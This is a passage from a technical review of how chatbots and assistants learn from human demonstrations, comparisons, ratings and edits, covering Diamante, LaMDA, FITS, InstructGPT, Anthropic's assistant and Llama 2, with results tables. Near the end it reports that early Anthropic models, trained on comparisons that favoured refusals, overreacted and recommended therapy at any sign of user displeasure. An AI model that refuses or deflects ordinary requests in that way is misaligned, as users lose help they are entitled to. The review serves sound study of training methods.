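No run used the preferences without the demonstrations either. The researchers could have left PLATO-XL unchanged, trained a separate scorer on the implied comparisons, and returned the best of 20 drafts. If this alone had reached, say, 1.70, the demonstrations would look much less important than they do when added first. The demonstrations also include preferences, because nearly a fifth of them are PLATO-XL drafts that an annotator chose from seven. Imitating them already teaches the model something about which of its replies people like.

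Another possible explanation is that longer replies helped the Diamante chatbot, as they helped BlenderBot. On the test set, the share of distinct words in the chatbot's output fell from 32.8% before training to 28.5% after, which can happen when replies become longer or more repetitive.

Lu and colleagues also applied the whole method to CDial-GPT, a Chinese model with only 104 million parameters. Its engagingness score more than tripled, from 0.14 to 0.48, but remained far below PLATO-XL's score without any feedback.

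### Did the scorer learn what people prefer?

The researchers tested the scorer on eight replies to each conversation in the test set: the annotator's final reply and the seven drafts. The jointly trained model ranked the annotator's reply first 54.4% of the time. The demonstrations-only model, which ranked the replies by probability, did so 11.2% of the time.

Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so ranking by probability was slightly worse than chance. The demonstrations-only model is a lightly retrained copy of PLATO-XL, which wrote the seven drafts, so it assigns them high probability. The annotator's reply was often something PLATO-XL would not have written.

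The same fact makes the 54.4% hard to interpret. People had written or revised 81% of the correct answers in the test set, while a model had written all the alternatives. A scorer could do well by recognising human writing without learning which replies are more enjoyable. The 19% of cases where annotators selected a draft unchanged would make a better test, because a model wrote every option, but Lu and colleagues don't report these separately. The side-by-side comparison of self-chats is some evidence that the scorer learned more than this, because the model wrote all the candidates and people still liked the ones the scorer chose.

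Another experiment in the ACL version bears on whether the annotators' decisions mattered. The researchers had PLATO-XL generate drafts for DuSinc, an existing Chinese dialogue dataset, so the people who wrote its replies had never seen or rejected those drafts. Joint training still helped. On 100 test conversations, crowdworkers preferred the jointly trained model's reply 39% of the time and the reply from the model without joint training 9% of the time, with 52% ties.

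Lu and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that the method generalises. It also shows that joint training can work without any preferences from the annotation step, by treating human replies as better than generated ones, as DITTO and SPIN do. The smaller margin doesn't prove that real rejections are more informative, since the dataset and the type of test were different. A direct check would replace Diamante's recorded drafts with new ones that no annotator had seen and keep everything else the same.

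### The safety scores

Average safety in self-chat rose from 1.788 for PLATO-XL to 1.908 with demonstrations and 1.988 with joint training. However, under the scoring guide, any reply that scores 0 for coherence also scores 0 for safety. PLATO-XL's averages for coherence and safety were identical, so incoherent replies could explain its entire shortfall in safety. The demonstrations-only version's averages were also nearly equal, at 1.912 for coherence and 1.908 for safety. The safety improvement may therefore come mostly from more coherent replies.

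The ACL version includes a test on harmful replies. Annotators collected 1,000 cases by steering PLATO-XL onto sensitive topics, such as self-harm, discrimination and conspiracy theories, until it gave an unsafe reply, and then rewriting that reply to be safe. The Diamante scorer ranked the safe version above the unsafe one 80.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for PLATO-XL's probabilities. When the Diamante chatbot replied to 100 of these conversations, crowdworkers judged 76% of its replies safe, compared with 0% for PLATO-XL.

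The comparison with PLATO-XL is unfair in both parts of the test, because the collection contains only conversations in which PLATO-XL had already given an unsafe reply. It would presumably have answered some conversations in a fresh sample safely. The Diamante chatbot's figures are more useful. Its training conversations were not about sensitive topics, so 76% is encouraging, but about a quarter of its replies were still unsafe. The test left out the demonstrations-only version, so it can't separate the effects of the two kinds of feedback.

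### Why the chatbot outscored its teachers

In the static test, the Diamante chatbot scored 1.93 for engagingness and the annotators' own replies scored 1.83. Lu and colleagues examined the 14 conversations out of 100 in which the chatbot did better. If every win was by one point, the annotators must have done better in about four others, so the chatbot's lead comes from roughly 18 of the 100 conversations.

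The researchers suggest that annotators find it hard to be engaging at every turn of a long conversation, and that the scorer helps the chatbot pick replies that people like. The comparison also favored the chatbot because it submitted the best of 20 attempts, while the annotator submitted one. In addition, 59% of the annotators' replies began as PLATO-XL drafts, of which 19% were used unedited and 40% were revised. An annotator who has to finish a 14-line conversation may well accept a draft that is merely good enough.

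Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) similarly found that Google's chatbot LaMDA gave interesting replies more often than crowdworkers did. They warn that the crowdworkers, who had little training and no incentive to write well, may be a weak baseline. The same caution applies to Diamante, although its annotators were more experienced.

### LaMDA's separate ratings

LaMDA is the closest predecessor to Diamante, as it also uses one network to generate replies and score them. It learned to score from ratings of single replies. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with it, and five other workers marked each reply as sensible or not, specific or not, and interesting or not. For safety, crowdworkers held another 8,000 conversations, some of them meant to provoke bad behaviour, and three workers checked each reply against a list of safety objectives.

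Thoppilan and colleagues trained the network to predict these ratings. In use, LaMDA generates several candidates and discards any whose predicted safety is below a threshold. It then returns the one with the highest value of

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting}).$$

One invented reply to the cat owner gives sound advice, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, for a total of 3.7. Another is a witty recommendation of a harmful remedy, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, for a total of 4.0. The witty reply has the higher quality score, but the safety filter removes it first. Diamante uses a single score with no such filter, so an unsafe reply could still rank highly if it is charming enough.

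The researchers also used the ratings to get new demonstrations. They scored 2.5 million lines of dialogue from the original training data, kept the 800,000 that scored well, and trained the model to imitate them. The table shows the percentage of replies with each property for the 137-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 |
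| After quality and safety training | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 |

Increasing the model's size from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised safety only from 84.8% to 88.0%, while fine-tuning the 2-billion-parameter model raised it to 93.8%. As with Diamante, the gains from fine-tuning come from both better drafts and a better way of choosing among them, because the original LaMDA chose from 16 samples according to their probability and length.

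Lu and colleagues give three reasons for preferring their approach. Detailed ratings are expensive, and raters often disagree about them. Learning to write and judge at the same time should keep the model from forgetting one skill while it learns the other. Earlier work had also found that training on rankings works better than training on yes-or-no labels. These arguments are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them. It includes no version of PLATO-XL that was trained on LaMDA-style ratings or that learned the two skills in sequence.

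### Later systems that learn from edits

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on a similar mixture of choices and edits. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators chose between replies from two different models and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. For some prompts, they then improved the chosen reply, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. The edited reply was ranked first, followed by the chosen reply and then the rejected one, and Meta trained its reward model on all three.

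Diamante's annotators also chose among the seven drafts when they revised one, since they first had to pick the best. But Lu and colleagues' ranking treats all seven drafts alike, so it loses the preference for that draft over the other six. Keeping that preference would have added up to 2.8 bits for each revised line, and annotators revised 41% of lines.

Llama 3's training also combines a preference loss with imitation:

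$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}},$$

where the second term is the negative log-likelihood of the chosen reply. In Diamante, the preference term trains a score, while here both terms act on the probabilities of replies. Meta's developers added the imitation term partly to stop the chosen reply from becoming less likely, which can happen with DPO alone.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) is about edits that people make for their own purposes, such as fixing a drafted email before sending it. Each edit supplies a text to imitate, a comparison between the new text and the draft, and a count of the small changes the user had to make. Diamante uses only the first two. The count could have distinguished drafts that needed one new word from drafts that the annotator threw away.

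The researchers also work out when edits behave like ordinary comparisons. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user who receives y changes it to y′. Their main assumption is that

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)},$$

where π* is the best model under the RLHF objective, with the expected editing cost c as a negative reward. The pair can enter the data in two ways: the model writes y and the user changes it to y′, or the reverse. The share of cases in which y′ is the edited version is

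$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid x, y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid x, y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,q(y \mid x, y')} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\right).$$

Substituting the assumption and the formula for π* gives the right-hand side, which is the Bradley-Terry model with higher scores for replies that need less editing. The assumption is demanding because it requires users to sometimes make a good reply worse, at exactly the right rate. Diamante's annotators saw seven drafts at a time and had instructions to improve on them, so their edits probably don't fit the assumption closely.

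Misra and colleagues argue that no single way of learning from a user's edit is always best. If a user fixes only half of what is wrong with a draft, a model that imitates the result learns the remaining faults, but the edited version is still better than the draft. They therefore train several models on the different kinds of feedback, try each one with users, and gradually favour the one whose drafts need the fewest changes. On two writing tasks with simulated users, this worked better than relying on any one kind of feedback. Casual conversation offers fewer such edits, because people have little reason to correct a chatbot's small talk for their own use. A dataset like Diamante would therefore still depend on hired annotators.

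## Tests that vary the feedback on the same conversations

The Diamante study never tested preferences without demonstrations. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test at Meta in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*. They collected several kinds of feedback on the same conversations, in a dataset called FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search), and trained a separate model on each kind.

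### Several kinds of feedback on each reply

Crowdworkers proposed 1,108 tasks for a chatbot that can search the internet, such as finding small dog breeds for people with allergies or choosing gravel for a driveway. Workers then chatted with a bot about one of these tasks and marked each of its replies as good or bad. For a bad reply, they also wrote a comment on what was wrong and picked the part of the system at fault. If the bot had searched for the wrong thing, the worker wrote a better search query. If it had overlooked a useful search result, the worker selected the relevant passage. For any other fault, the worker wrote a better reply.

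The chat then continued with the correction in place, so a weak bot did not get stuck. Other workers who checked the conversations judged that the bot had completed the task in 90.4% of them.

Workers rated all 38,523 bot replies in the first round of training data. They rated 19,868 as good, and for the rest they supplied 5,179 search queries, 6,875 passages and 6,601 written replies. There are nearly six times as many ratings as written replies, but each rating carries at most 1 bit. If a short reply carries 42 bits, the rough figure given earlier, the written replies contain about seven times as much information as the ratings, although much of it concerns wording.

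Xu and colleagues trained two chatbots, each with about 3 billion parameters, on this data. BlenderBot 2 reads the search results and replies in one step. SeeKeR first writes out the relevant knowledge and then uses it to reply.

### Three ways to learn from ratings

A model can learn from the written replies by imitating them. Learning from ratings requires a different method, because a bad rating gives the model nothing to imitate.

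For reranking, the researchers trained a separate classifier to predict whether a worker would rate a reply good. The chatbot generates several candidates and sends the one with the highest predicted rating. This is best-of-N with a scorer trained on ratings instead of comparisons.

Reward-based learning uses the same classifier during training. The chatbot writes candidate replies for the training conversations, the classifier picks the best, and the chatbot learns to imitate these picks.

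DIRECTOR, a method from Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, steers the reply token by token. It adds a second output layer, or head, to the network. The usual head gives every possible next token a probability. The second head estimates, for each of the same tokens, how likely the text is to be acceptable if it continues with that token. The system multiplies the two:

$$P(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\,P_{\text{class}}(\text{good} \mid x_t)^{\gamma}$$

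Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and γ sets the influence of the second head. At γ = 0 the model behaves like an ordinary language model. At γ = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule for the probability of a token given that the text is good.

In the earlier example, the model started its reply to the cat owner with "All" 40% of the time, "Brush" 10% and "Try" 5%. Suppose the second head gives these tokens 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The products are 0.08, 0.09 and 0.045, so "Brush" scores slightly higher than "All". With γ = 2, the products are 0.016, 0.081 and 0.041, and "All" has the lowest. A reranker could have avoided the dull reply only if the chatbot had also written a better candidate.

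The second head scores the whole vocabulary at once, so DIRECTOR is nearly as fast as an ordinary model. Arora and colleagues also tested DIRECTOR on offensive messages, using a version of BlenderBot with 400 million parameters. An independent classifier judged 90.3% of its replies safe, compared with 74.6% for reranking and 60.7% for the original model. However, a rating covers the whole reply, so the harmless words in a bad reply also count as bad examples.

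### Written replies against ratings

Crowdworkers chatted with the trained models and judged their replies in the same way as before. The table shows the share of good replies.

| Feedback | Learning method | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Comments | Predicting the comment | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Ratings | Reward-based learning | 36.4% | not reported |
| Ratings | Reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
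| Ratings | DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Written replies | Imitation | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to each part of the system | Imitation | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Ratings and corrections to each part | DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Written replies worked better than ratings for BlenderBot 2, but ratings worked better for SeeKeR. The ranking reversed mostly because written replies added 7.1 percentage points to BlenderBot 2's score and only 2.9 to SeeKeR's. Ratings with DIRECTOR added 4.6 points for BlenderBot 2 and 6.2 for SeeKeR.

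One plausible reason is that SeeKeR was better to begin with. A weak model rarely produces a good reply, so it has a lot to learn from seeing one. A stronger model produces good replies fairly often and may gain more from learning which of its replies to avoid. DIRECTOR also depends on the model's probabilities, so it can help more when good continuations are already likely.

SeeKeR's two-step design may also matter. It writes out the relevant knowledge before it replies, which determines much of the reply's content, and a better final reply doesn't directly train that first step. Adding corrections for the other parts of the system raised SeeKeR's score by 4.5 points over written replies alone, compared with 1.7 points for BlenderBot 2.

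The reversal is probably not due to chance. The second round of FITS contains 96,561 replies from the newly trained models. If the 13 trained models in the table contributed equally, each produced about 7,400 replies, and the margin of error for the difference between two models is about 1.6 points. The gaps between written replies and DIRECTOR are 2.5 and 3.3 points. But replies from the same conversation are not independent, so the true margin is wider.

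The result also depends on the measure. When workers scored each conversation as a whole out of five, BlenderBot 2 did better with written replies (3.37) than with DIRECTOR (3.07), which uses ratings. For SeeKeR, the two methods scored almost the same, at 3.47 and 3.48, slightly below its 3.52 without any feedback.

Two models are too few to explain the reversal, especially as they differ in both design and initial quality. Testing one design at several levels of initial quality would help separate these two factors. The two kinds of feedback also partly overlap, because the researchers could add highly rated bot replies to the written replies when training by imitation.

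FITS also doesn't test demonstrations against comparisons, because its workers rated one reply at a time. A classifier can predict such ratings partly by learning which topics the bot handles badly, which doesn't help it choose between two replies on the same topic. A comparison avoids this problem because both replies belong to the same conversation. The dataset contains implied comparisons between the written replies and the bot replies they replaced, but none of the methods in the table used these pairs for training.

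The best results came from combining ratings with corrections to each part of the system. For BlenderBot 2, corrections alone added 8.8 points, ratings alone added 4.6, and the two together added 13.8, about the sum of the separate gains. For SeeKeR, the separate gains were 7.4 and 6.2 points, but the combined gain was only 9.8. Corrections to each part also reduced the share of BlenderBot 2's replies with a poor search query from 12.1% to 8.4%, while training on written replies alone reduced it only to 11.6%.

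Meta also used the data, which included corrections of a small model's mistakes, to train a chatbot about 60 times larger. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe this 175-billion-parameter chatbot in *BlenderBot 3*. A single network carries out each step in turn, such as writing a search query or extracting knowledge from the results. The workers' queries helped train the query step, and the passages they selected helped train the knowledge step. In Xu and colleagues' test, 64.8% of BlenderBot 3's replies were good, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B, the language model it was built from, when prompted with five examples of each step. BlenderBot 3 also learned from many other dialogue datasets, so it is unclear how much FITS contributed.

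### Getting more from the same feedback

A kind of feedback may look weak only because the learning method doesn't make full use of it. In *The CRINGE Loss*, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained BlenderBot 2 on the FITS ratings in several ways and measured the word overlap (F1) between its replies and human-written ones. The untrained model scored 14.9, reranking 16.0, DIRECTOR between 16.7 and 17.5 depending on the version, and their own method, CRINGE, 17.8. CRINGE improved on reranking by more than reranking improved on the untrained model. Word overlap is a poor measure of conversation, but the result suggests that the FITS rankings of feedback types partly reflect the learning methods used.

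CRINGE turns a bad rating into comparisons between tokens. For each token in a bad reply, it samples an alternative from the model's own top predictions and minimises

$$-\log \sigma(s_{\text{alternative}} - s_{\text{bad}}),$$

where s is the raw score that the network gives a token. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, except that nobody judged the alternative. If the bad reply starts with "All" and the model suggests "Most", training favours "Most" even though it may lead to an equally dull reply. Good replies still train the model by ordinary imitation.

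In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) asked how much feedback BlenderBot 2 needs. They kept the ratings and written replies for only 20% of the bot turns in FITS, which left 1,376 written replies. After training on these alone, 39.4% of the bot's replies were good, close to the 40.3% that Xu and colleagues had reached with the full set. However, the average conversation score was 2.89, lower than before training.

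Shi and colleagues then used the workers' comments to produce more corrections. In one example, a worker objected to a sudden change of topic and suggested talking about fruit drinks. A second model generated 60 possible corrections from the conversation, the bad reply and the comment, and a classifier picked the best one. Adding these corrections, along with bot replies that the classifier predicted were good, raised the share of good replies to 41.9%. Using DIRECTOR as well raised it to 45.5%, not far below the 47.0% from the full set of ratings and corrections.

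Paid workers gave all of this feedback and had to rate every reply. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that members of the public rated only about 4.5% of BlenderBot 3's replies. Their ratings were also noisy. Crowdworkers judged 89.7% of the replies that users liked to be good, but also 53.2% of those that users had marked as nonsensical. The researchers built a reward model from users' feedback and crowdworkers' judgements, then used the model with CRINGE to train a new version of BlenderBot 3. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the new version's replies good, compared with 85.3% for the original.

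### Rewrites guided by real users

Users who seldom press a rating button may still say what they want changed. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations between real users and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o classify the users' messages and found that in 26.5% of them, the user retried an earlier request and included some feedback. For example, a user who had received 20 themes for a summer camp asked for 20 more and added "make them creative". Only 1.25% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction.

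Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction, or RLHI. The version that learns from follow-up messages works as follows:

1. Keep the users' messages, but replace ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B, the model to be trained.
2. When the user's next message contains feedback, have Llama rewrite its previous reply accordingly.
3. Remove low-quality pairs with the help of a reward model.
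4. Train Llama with DPO, treating the rewrite as better than the original.

The training prompts also include a short summary of each user's preferences, which Llama wrote from that user's past messages. Step 1 uses the users' messages to correct Llama replies that they never saw, since they were reacting to ChatGPT. A complaint that ChatGPT's answer was too short may not apply to the Llama reply that replaced it.

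In the main test, OpenAI's o3 model compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones in conversations from 100 users. It was asked to judge as the user would.

| Version of Llama | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% |
| DPO, new replies written without the follow-up | 46.3% |
| DPO, rewrites guided by the follow-up | 52.0% |
| The same, with the user's preferences in the prompt | 54.9% |

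Ten people also compared answers themselves, judging 50 turns each. They preferred RLHI's answers to those of the original Llama 72.6% of the time.

Much of the improvement did not depend on the follow-ups, which helped mainly with adapting to particular users. Without the preference summary in the test prompt, training with follow-ups raised the win rate by 19.5 points, while training on replies written without any feedback raised it by 13.8. On AlpacaEval, a general test without user histories, the length-corrected win rate rose from 20.9% to 35.2% with follow-ups and to 34.7% without them.

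Jin and colleagues then compared DPO with SFT trained on only the preferred replies. SFT scored lower on both the user test and the general benchmarks. It also did worse in another version of RLHI, where a reward model picked the best and worst of 64 replies. The researchers explain that SFT shows the model only good examples, while DPO also shows it what to avoid.

The DPO loss gives a more specific reason. Suppose Llama first wrote "Cats shed in spring. Brush it often." The owner asks how often, and the rewrite is "Cats shed in spring. Brush it every day." Both replies begin with "Cats shed in spring. Brush it", so the log-probabilities of those words cancel in the DPO loss, and training can concentrate on the words that changed. SFT also trains on the shared opening, which Llama was already likely to write.

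This result doesn't show that comparisons are better than human demonstrations, because Llama wrote the rewrites. SFT trained the model to imitate text it could already produce when given the follow-up message. A person's rewrite might contain a joke or advice that Llama would never have produced, and the model would then learn more from imitating it. Both methods also used the same human input, the follow-up messages.

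The quality filter made an even larger difference. DPO on the guided rewrites improved results on the user test by 23.4 points with the filter but only 2.5 without it. On general benchmarks, the gains were 17.7 and 3.3 points, respectively. Jin and colleagues blame the weaker unfiltered results on unclear requests, harmful feedback and follow-ups that contradict the user's original request. Their filter removed pairs if the reward model scored the rewrite below the original reply, if the original was short or scored very badly, or if the two scores were far apart. Because the filter used outside judgements of quality, the 23.4-point gain can't be credited to the users' messages alone.

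### Tests from 2026

Misra and colleagues also compared SFT and DPO on the same user edits. Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries and emails, and a larger model simulated a user with hidden preferences, such as a brief style or a question-and-answer format. The simulated user corrected everything it disliked in one version of the test, and only a random selection of faults in the other. The table shows how much a user who corrected everything had to edit the trained model's drafts, relative to their length. Lower is better.

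| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO, edited text over draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

DPO did better than SFT on both tasks when the training edits were partial. With full edits, SFT did much better on summaries and DPO did better on emails. The researchers' theory explains why partial edits are a problem for imitation. Under their assumptions about users,

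$$D(\text{edited}, \text{ideal}) \le (1-\gamma)\,D(\text{draft}, \text{ideal}),$$

where D measures how far apart two distributions of replies are, and γ is now the smallest chance that a user turns a draft directly into the ideal reply. A model that imitates perfectly ends up as far from the ideal as the edited texts are. If γ is 0.9, at most a tenth of the original distance remains, but if it is 0.1, up to nine-tenths may remain. The guarantee for DPO doesn't depend on γ, but it does require the training pairs to cover the kinds of reply that the model might give.

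Combining the losses worked very well for summaries, but with partial edits to emails it was hardly better than no training. Models trained with DPO or the combined method tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repetition before measuring, but the problem may still partly explain why DPO made summaries worse than no training in one case. The tests used simulated users editing documents, so the methods could rank differently in conversation.

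Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use WildChat follow-ups without producing rewrites or pairs. They show the model the user's next message and calculate how this changes the probability of each token in the earlier reply:

$$A_i = \log p_{\text{after}}(y_i) - \log p_{\text{before}}(y_i),$$

where p_after is the token's probability when the model can see the follow-up and p_before is its probability when it can't. Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely. In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, receives a full sentence, and complains. Once the model has seen the complaint, the extra words become less probable, so training discourages them. An unrelated follow-up barely changes the probabilities and therefore has little effect.

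Filtering for feedback also helped when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B. Training on 14,000 conversations that contained feedback raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on the same number of randomly chosen conversations raised it to 50.7%, but the score on hard maths and coding questions fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4.

SFT on the assistant's original replies in the selected conversations lowered a smaller Qwen model's AlpacaEval win rate from 37.9% to 18.9%, while the new method raised it to 46.1% using the same conversations. SFT also lowered the model's scores on all the other benchmarks, including creative writing. This comparison is a poor test of demonstrations, though, because some of the replies came from the much older GPT-3.5 and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Using replies corrected to address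 the users' complaints would have made the test fairer.

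## General assistants: demonstrations first, comparisons second

A general assistant starts out as a language model that has only learned to continue text, and such a model may not answer its user. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from OpenAI's GPT-3. Given a French prompt for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with three more story ideas, none of them about a frog. This is a reasonable continuation, since writing exercises on the web often come in lists. A demonstration could teach the model to write the story instead, but choosing between two responses like this one would not.

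### InstructGPT

OpenAI built its InstructGPT models from GPT-3 in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote ideal answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them through SFT.
2. The contractors ranked four to nine model replies to each of a larger set of prompts, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict their preferences.
3. PPO trained the SFT model to earn high scores from the reward model on further prompts, which needed no human labels.

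| Training data | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Prompts for PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

There was also a practical reason to start with demonstrations. Few people sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so the contractors had to invent most of the prompts for step 1. OpenAI then released a model trained only on demonstrations, and its users supplied most of the prompts for the later steps. Models trained on demonstrations also wrote most of the replies that the contractors ranked.

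A ranking of four replies contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the rankings yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before removing ties. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because it trained on the same reply up to eight times. They prevented this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

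The demonstrations still contain more information by the rough measure used earlier. They averaged 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. At 3 bits per token, they total about 1.7 million bits. A ranking of nine replies carries at most 18.5 bits, so all the rankings together carry at most about 610,000 bits. As before, much of the information in the demonstrations concerns wording.

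The contractors then compared the models' replies to prompts from new customers. Among the 175-billion-parameter models, they preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73.4% of the time and to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included some well-chosen examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3.

The demonstrations alone also helped a lot. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. The FLAN model won only 29.8% of its comparisons with the SFT model, which had learned from fewer than 13,000 demonstrations, and the T0 model won only 26.8%. The public collections mostly contain tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming.

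The 73.4% figure shows that rankings helped on top of demonstrations, but not that ranking is a better use of a contractor's time than writing, because InstructGPT learned from both kinds of data and the SFT model only from demonstrations. A fairer test would have given the SFT model another 33,000 demonstrations. The result also applies more to general assistance than to conversation, as only 8.4% of the customers' prompts were chat.

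### Losses on standard tests

InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests graded automatically against known answers. The table shows the 175-billion-parameter models' scores without worked examples in the prompt. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with original training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
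| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a likely continuation (accuracy, %) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

RLHF caused only part of these losses. Most of the decline on DROP came from fine-tuning on demonstrations, while translation got worse mainly during PPO. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the SFT model scored 35.9 on DROP, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3, so it had probably learned an unsuitable way of answering rather than lost the skill. The PPO model scored 27.8 even with examples.

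The last column shows the remedy that OpenAI adopted for InstructGPT. During PPO, the researchers kept training the model to predict text from GPT-3's original training data. They added this term to the RLHF objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{original text}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big], \qquad \gamma = 27.8.$$

This recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation but little on DROP, and the contractors liked the replies about as much as before. Raising the KL penalty to 100 times its usual strength instead did not repair the losses in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The penalty did affect how contractors rated the replies. They gave poor ratings when its coefficient, β, was 0 or 2, and the best ratings when it was about 0.01 to 0.02.

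### Anthropic's assistant: comparisons almost from the start

Bai and colleagues skipped training on written demonstrations. They started with a 52-billion-parameter model that had been trained, through context distillation, to reply roughly as it would if its prompt contained example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The examples in one prompt were thus enough to get the model to answer its users, which is much of what InstructGPT's demonstrations were needed for.

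Crowdworkers then compared this model's replies during live chats, producing 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. Another 52,000 came from chats with best-of-N replies, and the last 22,000 from five weeks of chats with the regularly updated RLHF models. Better candidate replies partly replaced the demonstrations used elsewhere by giving workers good options to choose from.

Roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers selected them for how well and how variedly they wrote, without checking whether they made the expected choices. They reasoned that someone who holds an interesting conversation probably also has good judgement about replies. Writing was easier to check than judgement, but selecting for it may have contributed to the low agreement between workers and researchers.

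Bai and colleagues also used a language model to write many of the user prompts for reinforcement learning. They showed it about ten good human queries at a time and asked for more, which gave them 369,000 prompts in addition to 137,000 from the comparison data. Models trained with RLHF learned about equally fast from both kinds.

Bai and colleagues' model, trained mainly on comparisons, did about as well as professional writers hired to compose ideal conversations with an assistant. For each of the writers' final replies, the researchers sampled 17 replies from the model and used the one that the reward model ranked in the middle, so the model got no benefit from best-of-N. Crowdworkers preferred the model's reply to the writer's 56% of the time, and that of a version trained only for helpfulness 51% of the time. Bai and colleagues caution that many of the writers' questions were easy and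 that a skilled human assistant would still be much more useful in practice.

Comparisons were less useful when none of the drafts was good. When Bai and colleagues collected data on harmful requests, they told workers to choose the more harmful reply, so that the conversations would expose the model's weaknesses. Training then favoured the other reply, which was often just a refusal. The data rarely contained a thoughtful answer that explained the problem with a request. Some early models overreacted, recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues proposed asking workers to choose the best reply instead. A few dozen written examples of good replies might also have helped.

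### Why Llama 2's developers stopped writing

Meta's developers used both demonstrations and comparisons to train their Llama 2 chat models, and shifted toward comparisons partway through. According to *Llama 2* (2023), they began with public demonstrations but found many of them too uniform and of poor quality, especially for dialogue. Replacing millions of these examples with several thousand better ones from their own annotators improved the results, much as LIMA's developers had found. They stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540.

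The developers stopped collecting demonstrations after they compared the annotators' answers on 180 examples with answers sampled from the SFT model. To their surprise, the model's answers were often as good. They concluded that the annotators' effort would be more useful on comparisons, and eventually collected 1,418,091 of them, about 51 for every demonstration.

If a model already writes as well as its annotators, imitating more of their answers is unlikely to improve it much, but the annotators may still be able to tell its better answers from its worse ones. The evidence for this was informal, since the developers reviewed the answers themselves and gave no win rate. They also found that models trained on data from different annotation companies performed very differently, so better writers might have kept demonstrations useful for longer.

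The annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two replies, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. The developers chose this simple format mainly to cover a wide variety of prompts. The replies came from different versions of the model with different sampling settings, to make them more varied.

Unlike Anthropic's researchers, Meta's developers built the strength of each preference into the reward model's loss, as a margin m:

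$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

With a score gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 when m is 0 and 0.31 when m is 1. A larger margin for clear preferences therefore pushes those scores further apart. The margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear winner. On Meta's helpfulness test, the model predicted 80.7% of the choices that annotators marked as significantly better, but only 54.7% of those marked as negligibly better. Accuracy was still rising with more data when Meta published the results.

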